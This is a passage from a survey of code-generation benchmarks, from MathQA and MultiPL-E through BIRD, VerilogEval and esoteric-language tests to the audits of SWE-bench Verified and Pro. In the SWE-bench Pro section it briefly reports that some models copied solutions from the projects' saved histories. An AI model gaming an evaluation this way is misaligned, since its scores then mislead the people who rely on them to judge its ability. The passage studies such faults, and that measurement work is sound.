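| Add the speeds | `add(n1,n2)` | `t0 = n1 + n2` | 5 |
| Divide the distance by the total speed | `divide(n3,#0)` | `t1 = n3 / t0` | 3 |
| Add the starting time | `add(n0,#1)` | `answer = n0 + t1` | 7 |

Here `#0` and `#1` stand for the results of the first and second steps. Austin and colleagues dropped the 45 per cent of problems whose program didn't produce the stated answer, which left 23,914. They then tested their models in both languages, first with four solved examples in the prompt and then after fine-tuning on 19,209 problems. A problem counted as solved if any sampled program gave the right answer:

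| Parameters | MathQA's language, examples only (%) | Python, examples only (%) | MathQA's language, fine-tuned (%) | Python, fine-tuned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16.5 | 12.5 | 79.0 | 74.7 |
| 68 billion | 16.8 | 22.3 | 82.8 | 79.5 |
| 137 billion | 16.7 | 33.4 | 83.8 | 81.2 |

Given only four examples, larger models did better in Python but not in MathQA's language, probably because their training data contained Python and nothing like MathQA's language. Fine-tuning removed Python's advantage. But MathQA's language is little more than a list of arithmetic operations, and few real domain-specific languages come with 19,000 solved problems for fine-tuning.

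### Translating HumanEval and MBPP

*MultiPL-E* (Cassano, Gouwar and colleagues, 2022) translates HumanEval and MBPP into 18 other programming languages, using a separate translation program for each. These programs are short, typically about 200 lines, because they convert only the function's signature, the tests, the types and some words in the description, and leave the solution for the model to write.

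One HumanEval task asks for the largest negative and the smallest positive whole number in a list, with `None` in place of either if there isn't one. With the function's name shortened to `lsi`, the Python version and a Rust version look roughly like this:

| Part | Python | Rust |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | `def lsi(lst):` | `fn lsi(lst: Vec<isize>) -> (Option<isize>, Option<isize>)` |
| Input in a test | `[2, 4, 1, 3, 5, 7]` | `vec![2, 4, 1, 3, 5, 7]` |
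| Expected output | `(None, 1)` | `(None, Some(1))` |
| Word in the description | list | vector |

Rust is a typed language, so the signature must specify the types of the inputs and output. `Option<isize>` means a whole number or nothing, and the number 1 must be written as `Some(1)`. Most HumanEval tasks already state their types, but MBPP tasks don't, so the software infers them from the values in the tests. It also adds a signature to each MBPP prompt and hides the tests, so the task differs from the original.

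The task descriptions sometimes have to change with the language too. Perl has no separate values for true and false, so the Perl version of one task asks for 1 or an empty string instead. The software also has to use the right comparison for each language when it checks results, because in some languages `==` doesn't compare the contents of two lists.

MBXP similarly rewrites the signatures and generates new tests for each language, and *A Survey of Neural Code Intelligence* (2024) describes a related framework that converts Python datasets into 12 languages.

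### What translation loses

Some tasks can't be translated. Cassano and colleagues left out three HumanEval tasks whose prompts contain a Python helper function, such as `decode_cyclic`, and up to five more in some typed languages. They left out SQL and C because those languages have no natural equivalent for some of Python's data types.

The remaining tasks still reflect what Python programmers find useful. They involve lists, dictionaries and text, but not the features that lead people to choose another language, such as Rust's control over memory. A model could also write Rust in the style of Python and pass, since the tests check only the result. A high score on translated tasks therefore shows that a model can write simple functions in a language, but not that it uses the language well.

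Small choices in the translation also affect scores. Changing the comment style raised Codex's pass@1 by 1.9 percentage points in Racket and lowered it by 3.1 in PHP. In Perl, pass@1 fell by 8 points when the prompt no longer named the function's inputs. A gap of a few points between two languages may therefore come from the translation.

Codex did about as well in JavaScript as in Python. Because the JavaScript tasks were new, Cassano and colleagues took this as a sign that memorised Python solutions had little effect on Codex's score. But a model that has memorised a method in Python may be able to write it in JavaScript, so the evidence is fairly weak.

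In *Multi-LCB*, Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues (2026) avoid most of this translation by testing whole programs. To test a function in Java, software has to turn `binomial_coeff(5, 2) == 10` into several lines of Java. If the program instead reads "5 2" and prints "10", the same test works for every language. They converted the LiveCodeBench contest problems to this format and ran 24 openly available models on them in 12 languages.

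### Scores in common and rare languages

The results below are pass@1 on LiveCodeBench problems from February to May 2025, averaged over ten runs:

| Model | Python (%) | C++ (%) | Java (%) | Go (%) | Rust (%) | Scala (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 74.0 | 75.8 | 73.9 | 56.7 | 47.7 | 57.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 71.1 | 72.3 | 70.4 | 69.9 | 70.5 | 54.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66.3 | 68.0 | 67.8 | 55.0 | 63.1 | 62.3 |
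| Qwen3-8B | 46.3 | 39.7 | 36.7 | 25.8 | 20.5 | 27.0 |

Qwen3-235B-Thinking leads GPT-OSS-120B by 3 points in Python but trails it by 23 in Rust, so someone choosing between them for Rust would pick the weaker one if they looked only at Python scores.

All 12 of these languages are widely used. Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2026), in *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?*, added two that are so new that models had seen almost no code in them. They translated HumanEval and MBPP into Gleam and MoonBit with ChatGPT's help, then corrected the results by hand. They also built a harder set, McEval-Hard. OpenAI's o3-mini, a model from early 2025, had these pass@1 scores:

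| Language | Public GitHub projects | HumanEval (%) | MBPP (%) | McEval-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,500,000 | 96.8 | 84.3 | 88.9 |
| Java | 18,700,000 | 92.9 | 73.4 | 86.4 |
| R | 981,000 | 74.5 | 66.9 | 80.1 |
| Lua | 517,000 | 84.0 | 67.4 | 69.1 |
| Haskell | 155,000 | 87.2 | 75.6 | 84.0 |
| Julia | 81,000 | 83.7 | 77.9 | 73.2 |
| Racket | 22,200 | 79.7 | 66.6 | 52.1 |
| Gleam | 2,900 | 4.6 | 7.8 | 0.2 |
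| MoonBit | 400 | 7.3 | 15.0 | 1.1 |

The scores don't fall steadily as the amount of public code falls. Haskell has less than a sixth as many projects as R, but o3-mini scored higher in Haskell on all three sets. The sharp drop comes between Racket and Gleam. Up to 90 per cent of o3-mini's failures in Gleam were syntax errors.

Even the few successes in MoonBit may not show much knowledge of the language. One MBPP task is to calculate the volume of a cube. The prompt already contains the signature, `fn volume_cube(l: Int) -> Int`, and the model only has to add `return l * l * l;`, which would also be valid in Java.

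The accuracy gap between established languages seems to be much smaller for newer models, at least when they can run their code. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (Wu, Anderson and Guha, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 100 LiveCodeBench problems in Python, Java, Rust and OCaml. The models worked as agents that could write files, run the tests and revise their programs. Accuracy varied little between languages, except that Google's Gemma did much worse in OCaml.

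The languages differed more in how many tokens and steps the models needed. On the same problem, the models produced 1.28 to 1.69 times as many tokens in OCaml as in Python. A Qwen model typically had a correct Python program after one step but needed six steps in OCaml. A benchmark that reports only the share of solved tasks would not measure these differences.

### Why domain-specific languages are different

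A domain-specific language often has little public code for a model to learn from. Some companies have private languages, whose grammar may not appear in a model's training data. The public code that does exist may be out of date. Models asked to write SysML v2, a language for describing engineering systems, often write in the style of version 1.

Checking generated code can also require special equipment or software. A Python function can be checked with only Python and a few tests, but a database query needs a database, and a circuit needs a simulator or a physical device. This may be one reason tests are scarce. *A Survey on LLM-based Code Generation for Low-Resource and Domain-Specific Programming Languages* (2024), which started from more than 27,000 papers, found that most of these languages had no benchmark.

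Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *DSL-Bench*, put together tasks in 18 domain-specific languages. They check each answer twice. The first check is whether the language's own software accepts the program, and the second is whether the program does what the task requires. Seven models passed the first check 31.4 per cent of the time and the second only 11.6 per cent. The average for the second check varied greatly between languages:

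| Language | Used for | How the benchmark checks the result | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDScript | video games | runs the code in a game engine | 47.1 |
| Verilog | digital circuits | simulates the circuit | 42.4 |
| Behavior Tree XML | robot behaviour | checks the structure and flow of data | 0.7 |
| Nextflow | processing biological data | checks the structure and flow of data | 0 |
| OpenQASM 3 | quantum computers | checks the quantum circuit | 0 |
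| UFL | equations in scientific computing | compares mathematical forms | 0 |

Models sometimes did poorly even in languages that looked familiar. Verilog-A looks much like Verilog but describes analogue circuits, in which voltages and currents change continuously, and the models did much worse on it. Behavior Tree XML uses a common text format, and models often wrote valid files that arranged the robot's actions incorrectly.

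The choice of language accounted for 77 per cent of the variation in correct answers, and the choice of model for 8 per cent. Each language has its own tasks and checker, so these figures don't show that some languages are inherently harder. There are only 30 GDScript tasks, and they might simply be easier. A checker that looks at structure may also reject a workable program that is organised differently.

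The scores also do not show how well the best systems of 2026 perform, because the seven models were all openly available and five had 32 billion parameters or fewer. On five of the languages, giving the models relevant documentation and letting them repair their answers with the checker's feedback raised the share of correct answers by an average of 16.3 percentage points.

### SQL: the BIRD benchmark

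*Can LLM Already Serve as A Database Interface?* (Li, Hui and colleagues, 2023) presents BIRD, which has 12,751 questions about 95 databases from 37 fields, such as banking, sport and health care. The databases are meant to be as large and untidy as those people use at work. One stores salaries as text, with "US$" in front and commas inside the numbers, so a query for the average salary must first remove these symbols and convert the text to numbers.

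The model receives the question and a description of the database. It may also receive a hint containing knowledge that the question assumes, such as the rule that only an account's owner can apply for a loan. Two people independently wrote a query for each question. If the two queries gave different results, experts resolved the disagreement.

The main score is execution accuracy. The software runs the model's query and the reference query on the same database and accepts the answer if the results are identical:

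execution accuracy = questions with identical results / all questions

This allows for different ways of writing a query, but testing on a single database is like running a single unit test. If a question asks for customers over 65, a model's query that also returns 65-year-olds passes as long as the database contains none.

A second score rewards speed. A correct query scores the square root of the ratio of the reference query's running time to its own, and a wrong query scores 0. For example, a correct query that takes one second when the reference takes four scores √4, or 2.

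In 2023, GPT-4 scored 54.89 per cent on the test questions with hints and 34.88 per cent without them. People scored 92.96 per cent with hints and 72.37 per cent without. The hints raised both scores by about 20 points. Much of the difficulty is therefore knowing what the data mean, which Python exercises rarely test.

Later scores are hard to interpret because many reference answers are faulty. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, examined 498 questions from BIRD's development set and found errors in 52.8 per cent of them. One question is about pupils in grades 1 to 12, but its reference query uses a column that also includes kindergarten. The count includes ambiguous questions, so it doesn't mean half the reference queries are wrong. In Spider 2.0-Snow, another SQL benchmark, 62.8 per cent of the 121 questions with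 public answers had errors.

Jin and colleagues then corrected 100 BIRD questions and retested 16 systems. CHESS rose from 62 to 81 per cent and from seventh place to first, and other systems moved by up to nine places. With only 100 questions, small differences between systems mean little, but a 19-point gain on the same questions is too large to ignore. BIRD's faults can therefore change which system appears to be the best, while HumanEval's matter mainly for scores near the maximum.

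### Verilog: the VerilogEval benchmark

Engineers use Verilog to describe digital circuits, and other software turns those descriptions into a chip design. *VerilogEval* (Liu, Pinckney and colleagues, 2023) contains 156 problems from HDLBits, a website that teaches Verilog. The problems range from simple circuits to finite state machines, whose output depends on earlier inputs as well as the current one.

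The model receives a description and the module header, which names the circuit's inputs and outputs much as a signature does for a function. The simulator Icarus Verilog then runs the model's circuit, which passes if its outputs match those of a reference circuit for a fixed series of inputs. Four combinations cover every case for a circuit that should output 1 only when both of its inputs are 1, but a circuit that adds two 32-bit numbers has 2^64 combinations, so a simulation can try only a tiny fraction of them.

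VeriThoughts, a later benchmark, replaces simulation with a mathematical proof that the two circuits are equivalent, as *VeriInteresting* (2026) explains. This formal verification is easier for circuits than for most programs because a circuit has a fixed number of parts.

Every VerilogEval problem has a description written by a person, and most also have one written by a machine. *Revisiting VerilogEval* (2024) uses only the human descriptions because the others can be too detailed, much like DJANGO's line-by-line pseudo-code. Scores on the human descriptions include:

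| System | Procedure | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2, 7 billion parameters | one attempt | 9.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | one attempt | 36.3 |
| GPT-4 | one attempt | about 63 |
| MAGE | several agents | 95.9 |
| ChipCraftBrain | several agents, average of seven runs | 97.2 |
| ChipAgents | several agents | 97.4 |

The scores for the two small models come from *LLM4RTL* (2026) and the others from *ChipCraftBrain* (2026). In its best run, ChipCraftBrain solved 154 problems, 133 on the first try. Six others needed no language model because an ordinary program could work out the circuit from a table of its outputs.

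One problem is worth 0.6 points, so the order of the top three is not meaningful. VerilogEval is now nearly saturated for such systems, even though the models in DSL-Bench averaged only 42.4 per cent on Verilog. A low score for a model working alone may therefore be a poor guide to what a system can do with a simulator and several attempts.

### Does skill transfer between languages?

One could argue that a Python score measures an ability more general than skill in Python. Most of the work in a contest problem is finding a method, and a programmer who has found one can implement it in any language after reading the manual.

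*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested this with languages that hardly anyone uses. Brainfuck programs are written with eight symbols, which are commands for moving along a row of memory cells and changing their contents. In Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning. The 80 problems are ordinary exercises, such as adding two numbers or counting primes, and the best models solved all of them in Python and JavaScript. In the esoteric languages, no model solved more than about 11 per cent, even with the language's documentation in the prompt and several rounds of feedback.

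These languages are difficult on purpose, and most human programmers would also struggle to write Brainfuck directly. The result shows that knowing a method isn't enough to write correct code, but it may exaggerate how hard a well-designed private language would be.

Three months later, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, ran the same problems in four of the languages with agents that could test their programs as often as they liked. GPT-5.4 had solved 2.5 per cent of the Brainfuck problems in a single response. As an agent, it solved 98.8 per cent. The table compares the agents' average over the four languages with the same models' scores on LiveCodeBench:

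| Model | LiveCodeBench (%) | Four esoteric languages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (highest reasoning setting) | 84.1 | 99.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.7 | 86.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.1 | 66.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 81.5 | 32.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.2 | 24.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 83.9 | 11.3 |

Five of the six models score within about three points of one another on LiveCodeBench, but their scores in the unfamiliar languages range from 11 to almost 100 per cent. So the strongest agents can apply their skill to a new language, but a good score in a familiar language isn't enough to identify them.

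Much of the transfer came from using Python to generate code in the other language. On one Brainfuck problem, Claude Opus 4.6 first wrote 1,884 characters of Brainfuck by hand, which failed, then wrote a Python program that generated 24,500 characters of Brainfuck, which passed. When Sharma and colleagues prohibited such generators, Opus solved 27 Brainfuck problems instead of 64, and GPT-5.4 solved 29 instead of 79. JavaScript and Rust worked nearly as well as Python for writing the generators.

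Describing this strategy to weaker agents barely helped. Giving them a library of Python helper functions raised the number of Brainfuck problems Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved from 12 to 64, but Claude Haiku 4.5 improved only from 4 to 7. All the agents also had an interpreter that showed them what their programs did. An agent would lack the feedback that made these results possible if its language had no interpreter, or if it were designing a circuit that only a physical device can test.

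Evidence from models without such tools is mixed. *Parallel-SFT* (2026) cites earlier research in which examples from one programming language often made a model worse at writing another than it was with no examples. *Across Programming Language Silos* (2025) found that code retrieved from another language can help, depending on how similar the two languages are. Models trained on many languages benefited more than those specialised in Python.

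Further training is the other way to add a language. Giagnorio and colleagues trained a general model on the little Gleam and MoonBit code they could find, then added the differences in weights between the original model and a version trained to follow instructions. This raised pass@1 on McEval-Hard from about 1 per cent to more than 25 per cent. That is a large gain from fewer than 30 million tokens per language, but o3-mini scored 52 per cent in Racket, the least common of the established languages, without extra training.

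## The six benchmarks compared, and what replaced them

Between 2015 and 2022, the tasks grew from single lines to whole programs, and researchers moved from comparing text to running tests. The official test sets compare as follows:

| Benchmark | Source of tasks | Test tasks | What the system sees | What it must write | Language | Tests per task | Usual grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
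| DJANGO (2015) | code of a web framework, described by one engineer | 1,805 | description of a line | one line | Python | none | exact match |
| CoNaLa (2018) | Stack Overflow | 500 | one-sentence request | snippet | Python | none | BLEU |
| HumanEval (2021) | OpenAI researchers | 164 | signature and docstring | function | Python | 7.7 | pass@k |
| MBPP (2021) | crowdworkers | 500 | short statement and the three tests | function | Python | 3 | any of 80 samples, later pass@k |
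| APPS (2021) | coding websites | 5,000 | long description, sometimes starter code | program or function | Python | 21.2 | strict accuracy |
| CodeContests (2022) | Codeforces | 165 | contest problem with examples | program | any, mostly C++ and Python | about 200 | 10@k |

One task changes the score by 0.02 percentage points on APPS but by 0.6 on HumanEval and CodeContests, so small score differences mean much less on the last two.

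### One request in six forms

Yin and colleagues use the example of removing duplicates from a list to explain how they mined CoNaLa. The table below uses invented examples to show how the same request might look in each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Prompt | Accepted answer |
|---|---|---|
| DJANGO | "convert items into a set, convert the result into a list, substitute it for items" | only `items = list(set(items))` |
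| CoNaLa | "remove duplicates from list `items`" | `list(set(items))`, with partial credit for similar text |
| HumanEval | `def drop_repeats(items: list) -> list:` and a docstring: "Keep only the first copy of each item", with `[3, 1, 3, 2]` giving `[3, 1, 2]` | any function body that passes the hidden tests |
| MBPP | "Write a function to remove duplicates from a list", plus three tests such as `assert drop_repeats([3, 1, 3, 2]) == [3, 1, 2]` | any function of that name that passes the three tests |
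| APPS | a story about a teacher who notes a name whenever a pupil raises a hand, and wants each name once, in order of first appearance | a program that reads the names and prints the list |
| CodeContests | a story in which somebody must delete the extra copies so that the remaining numbers come first in dictionary order, with up to 200,000 numbers and two seconds | a program that finds the right copies to keep in time |

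The DJANGO description names both conversions, so the system only has to write them in Python. For CoNaLa, the system has to choose the conversions itself, using the fact that a set keeps one copy of each item. Neither prompt mentions order, which a set doesn't preserve. In the standard version of Python, `list(set(items))` turns `[3, 1, 3, 2]` into `[1, 2, 3]`, so the only answer DJANGO accepts would fail in HumanEval.

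In CoNaLa, BLEU would again score a wrong answer above a correct one. `list(dict.fromkeys(items))`, which removes duplicates and keeps the order, scores 35, while `list(sorted(items))`, which leaves the duplicates in, scores 49.

In the MBPP version, only the tests show that order matters. Austin and colleagues point out that every MBPP task has three examples in the same format, while HumanEval's examples vary in number and style, as they do in professional code.

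For APPS, the system also has to find the request inside a story and handle input and output. The CodeContests version adds a requirement because the basic task would probably be too simple for a contest. Given 3, 1, 3, 2, the program must delete the first 3 rather than the second, leaving 1, 3, 2. If 100,000 numbers each occur twice, there are 2^100,000 ways to choose the copies, so the program can't try them all, and the system has to find a faster method without a hint in the prompt. One such method reads the numbers from left to right and skips any it has already kept. Before keeping a new number, it deletes the last one it kept if that number is larger and occurs again later, and repeats this as often as possible.

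### Why the scores can't be compared

AlphaCode's 34.2 per cent on CodeContests can't be compared directly with Codex's 28.8 per cent on HumanEval. Codex had one attempt at each short function, while AlphaCode generated a million programs for each contest problem and submitted up to ten.

Even for one system on one benchmark, the choice of measure can change the score several times over. The DJANGO figures in this table come from *Retrieval-Based Neural Code Generation* (2018), which tested a simple neural translation system for comparison:

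| System | Benchmark | Stricter measure (%) | More generous measure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural translation | DJANGO | exact match: 13.9 | BLEU: 67.3 |
| Codex | HumanEval | one sample: 28.8 | any of 100 samples: 72.3 |
| Google's largest 2021 model | MBPP | one sample: 15.1 | any of 80 samples: 59.0 |
| GPT-Neo | APPS, introductory | problems solved: 3.9 | tests passed: 14.7 |
| Codex | APPS, introductory | one sample: 4.1 | one sample chosen using the examples: 22.8 |
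| AlphaCode | CodeContests, validation | ten submissions from 1,000 samples: 21.0 | ten submissions from a million: 34.2 |

No fixed factor converts BLEU scores into exact-match accuracy. On Hearthstone cards, the translation system had a BLEU score of 55.0 but got no cards exactly right. Yin and Neubig acknowledged in 2017 that neither measure was ideal.

Readers of a summary can miss the difference between passing some tests and fully solving a problem. In their abstract, Hendrycks and colleagues write that GPT-Neo can pass about 20 per cent of the tests on introductory problems. That figure is for five attempts per problem, and GPT-Neo fully solved only 5.5 per cent of those problems in the same number of attempts.

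The number of samples can also affect which system scores higher. Li and colleagues warn that good results with few samples don't necessarily mean good results with many. A fair comparison therefore needs the same tasks, measure, and number of samples and submissions.

### Do rankings carry over to harder tasks?

An easy benchmark could still be useful if it ranked models in the same order as harder tasks would. When Matton and colleagues compared HumanEval with LBPP, their harder set of Python tasks, the two rankings matched only roughly.

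MBPP better predicted the LBPP ranking of the six models whose scores appear in the section on contamination. It ranked them in the same order as LBPP, except that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were within two points of each other on both benchmarks, swapped places. Six models are too few to show that MBPP is generally the better predictor.

LBPP also consists of short Python functions, so it reveals little about other kinds of work. Li and colleagues found that models trained only on GitHub code could solve simple programming tasks but very few contest problems. Models that were nearly tied on LiveCodeBench had very different scores in Sharma and colleagues' experiment with esoteric languages. A clear lead on an easy benchmark is some evidence of greater ability, but a near-tie doesn't mean two models will perform equally well elsewhere.

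### What none of the six measures

Most professional programming involves changing an existing program. DJANGO takes its lines from a large code base but doesn't give the system the rest of the code. In the other five benchmarks, the system writes new code that stands alone or needs only a few variables from the surrounding code.

The six benchmarks also provide little evidence of how well models use libraries. HumanEval rarely requires them, and CoNaLa often does but has no tests to check whether a library call works.

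None of the six benchmarks lets a system ask about an unclear requirement, and a question would count as a wrong answer. A programmer asked to remove duplicates, for example, might sensibly ask whether to keep the original order.

The benchmarks also don't measure security. A function that inserts a user's name directly into a database query can pass its tests by returning the right result for every ordinary name. An attacker could still change the query by entering a name that contains commands. Chen and colleagues warned that Codex could suggest insecure code, but HumanEval's tests check only whether functions behave correctly.

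The grading rules also don't reward code that other people can easily maintain. AlphaCode's solution to "Backspace", the contest problem about typing one string to get another, uses variables named `a`, `b` and `c`. It stores every matched letter in the list `c` but never uses the list. A colleague reviewing the program would probably ask for clearer names and the removal of `c`, but neither change would affect the score.

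### SWE-bench: repairing real projects

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests how well models modify existing code. Its tasks come from issues (bug reports or requests for changes) in 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, including Django. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains how an issue becomes a task.

Each task is built from an issue that programmers have already resolved and the pull request (a proposed change to a project) that resolved it. The pull request contains both the repair and new tests. The system receives the issue's text and the project's code from before the repair. It can edit any file but doesn't see the tests.

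The system must pass two groups of tests. Tests in the first group fail on the old code and pass once the original repair is applied, so they check whether the system has fixed the problem. Tests in the second group pass both before and after the repair, so they check that the system hasn't broken anything else.

The duplicates example might become an issue titled "Exported mailing list contains some addresses twice". The system would first have to find the cause, perhaps two functions that both add new subscribers. If it applied `list(set(addresses))` before the export, it would remove the duplicates but could fail an older test that expects the addresses in order of registration.

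Scores also depend on the scaffold, the software that lets a model search files, edit them and run programs. On SWE-bench Lite, an easier selection of tasks, GPT-4 solved 2.7 per cent with an early scaffold and 28.3 per cent with a later one. A user can't tell from a model's HumanEval score which of these results to expect.

Many of the original tasks were unfair. One was based on a report that scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, ignored a setting called `copy`. To pass, a system had to make the library display a warning with the exact wording that the project's programmers had agreed on in a discussion the system couldn't see.

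OpenAI therefore had 93 programmers examine 1,699 tasks, with three people checking each one. It dropped any task in which at least one of the three found a serious fault, which removed 68.3 per cent of the tasks, probably including some sound ones. From the rest, OpenAI chose 500 for SWE-bench Verified. With the best scaffold, GPT-4o scored 33.2 per cent on the new benchmark, up from 16 per cent on the original. The new selection was easier, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests that many of the discarded tasks had been nearly impossible.

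### Why OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six programmers reviewed each task.

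They found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of the 138. In 35.5 per cent, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution, and in 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features missing from the description. A further 5.1 per cent had other faults.

OpenAI audited only tasks that were difficult for o3, so the 59.4 per cent doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The figure corresponds to about 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16.4 per cent. A system that solved all the others would score 83.6 per cent, less than three points above the record.

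Contamination made some of the faulty tasks solvable. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a new setting called `edit_only`, which wasn't clearly specified in the task description. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that Django had added this setting in about version 4.1.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about the tasks, and used another model to check that GPT-5 hadn't given away the answers. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the description and exact repair of a Django task from its identifier alone. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 also reproduced details of original repairs. This is strong evidence that all three had seen some of the tasks, but the effect on their scores remains unclear because OpenAI published examples and not a count.

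### The 2026 audit of SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. Its tasks are longer, and 731 of them are public. The next day, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, warned against the change. It described an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, done with Claude, which found that the tests often barely checked the requested feature.

In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. The best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter had flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of these broken (27.4 per cent of the 731). Five programmers per task also reviewed the 286 and judged 249 broken (34.1 per cent). OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent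 of all the tasks are broken. The true share could be higher, since neither group reviewed the other 445.

If 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, a system that solved every sound task and no broken ones would score 70 per cent. A model that scored 80.3 per cent must therefore have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Weak tests could explain some of these passes, because OpenAI also counted a task as broken if its tests accepted incomplete work. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some models also copied solutions from the projects' saved histories, which is why the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro.

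### Old faults in new benchmarks

The SWE-bench family has much the same faults as the six older benchmarks:

| Fault | Older benchmark | SWE-bench Verified or Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require an unstated name | MBPP's tests call a function that the statement doesn't name | tests for the code checker Pylint import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions |
| Description omits a requirement | an MBPP statement doesn't mention that a nested list must be flattened | tests for the mathematics library SymPy cover three issues, but the description covers one |
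| Tests miss errors | MBPP's task 11 accepts a function that deletes every copy of a character | users of the forum software NodeBB should be able to register without an email address, but both tests supply one |
| Expected result is wrong | HumanEval's Task 47 has the wrong median in its docstring | a test for the program flipt treats "is not one of" as "is one of" |
| Solutions are public | GitHub has many copies of HumanEval | models can recite repairs to Django |

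Using real projects may even make some of these faults more likely. Programmers write the tests in a pull request to check their own repair, not every possible repair. They can also clear up a vague issue by asking the person who reported it, while a system tested on SWE-bench gets the same vague issue and can't ask anyone about it.

Benchmarks for tasks other than coding have these problems too. Stanford HAI's *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025) describes a method that looks for questions on which unusually many models fail, then has a language model assess them before people do. Across nine AI benchmarks, 84 per cent of the flagged questions were faulty, though this figure doesn't measure how many faulty questions the method missed. In one case, correcting a benchmark moved DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest to second place.

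Benchmarks can contain mistakes even after careful review. Reviewers spent an average of three hours on each task in Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark for agents that use the command line, but Claude Opus 4.5 still gave low ratings to the tests for 15 tasks. In *Every Benchmark is Broken*, jonathanpgabor checked those 15 and judged two to be fine and three too specialised to assess, which leaves ten with real problems. In one of the ten, the reference solution breaks the task's instructions.

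The post recommends correcting benchmarks regularly, as programmers do with software. A benchmark maintainer objects in a comment that every correction makes new scores harder to compare with old ones. Developers often withdraw old models, so nobody can test them again.

*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes publishing an audit trail with every score. The audit trail would list known faults, unstated requirements and checks for leaked tasks, and give a second score on any cleaner subset. OpenAI released its reviewers' judgements with SWE-bench Verified in 2024, but Ganhotra notes that it didn't publish a verdict for each task in either 2026 audit. Outsiders therefore can't remove the tasks that OpenAI considers broken and recalculate the scores.

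Audit trails would be especially useful for private benchmarks. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1 per cent on its internal benchmark Expert-SWE, without explaining what the tasks were or how it had checked them.

### Newer directions

Some newer benchmarks use larger tasks. Meta's ProgramBench, released in May 2026, gives an agent a program that it can run but not read, and the program's documentation. The agent has six hours to write a new program that behaves the same way. The 200 programs include the database system SQLite and the video tool FFmpeg, according to Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*. As with strict accuracy in APPS, a task counts as solved only if every test passes. Because the original programs are open source, models may have seen their code in training.

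Other benchmarks use code that has never been public. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) presents ten tasks from companies' private codebases, such as correcting bills and calculating taxes. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest score, 38.8 per cent, which fits 31 successes in 80 attempts. Repeated attempts make the score on these tasks more precise, but ten tasks can represent only a small part of the work companies do.
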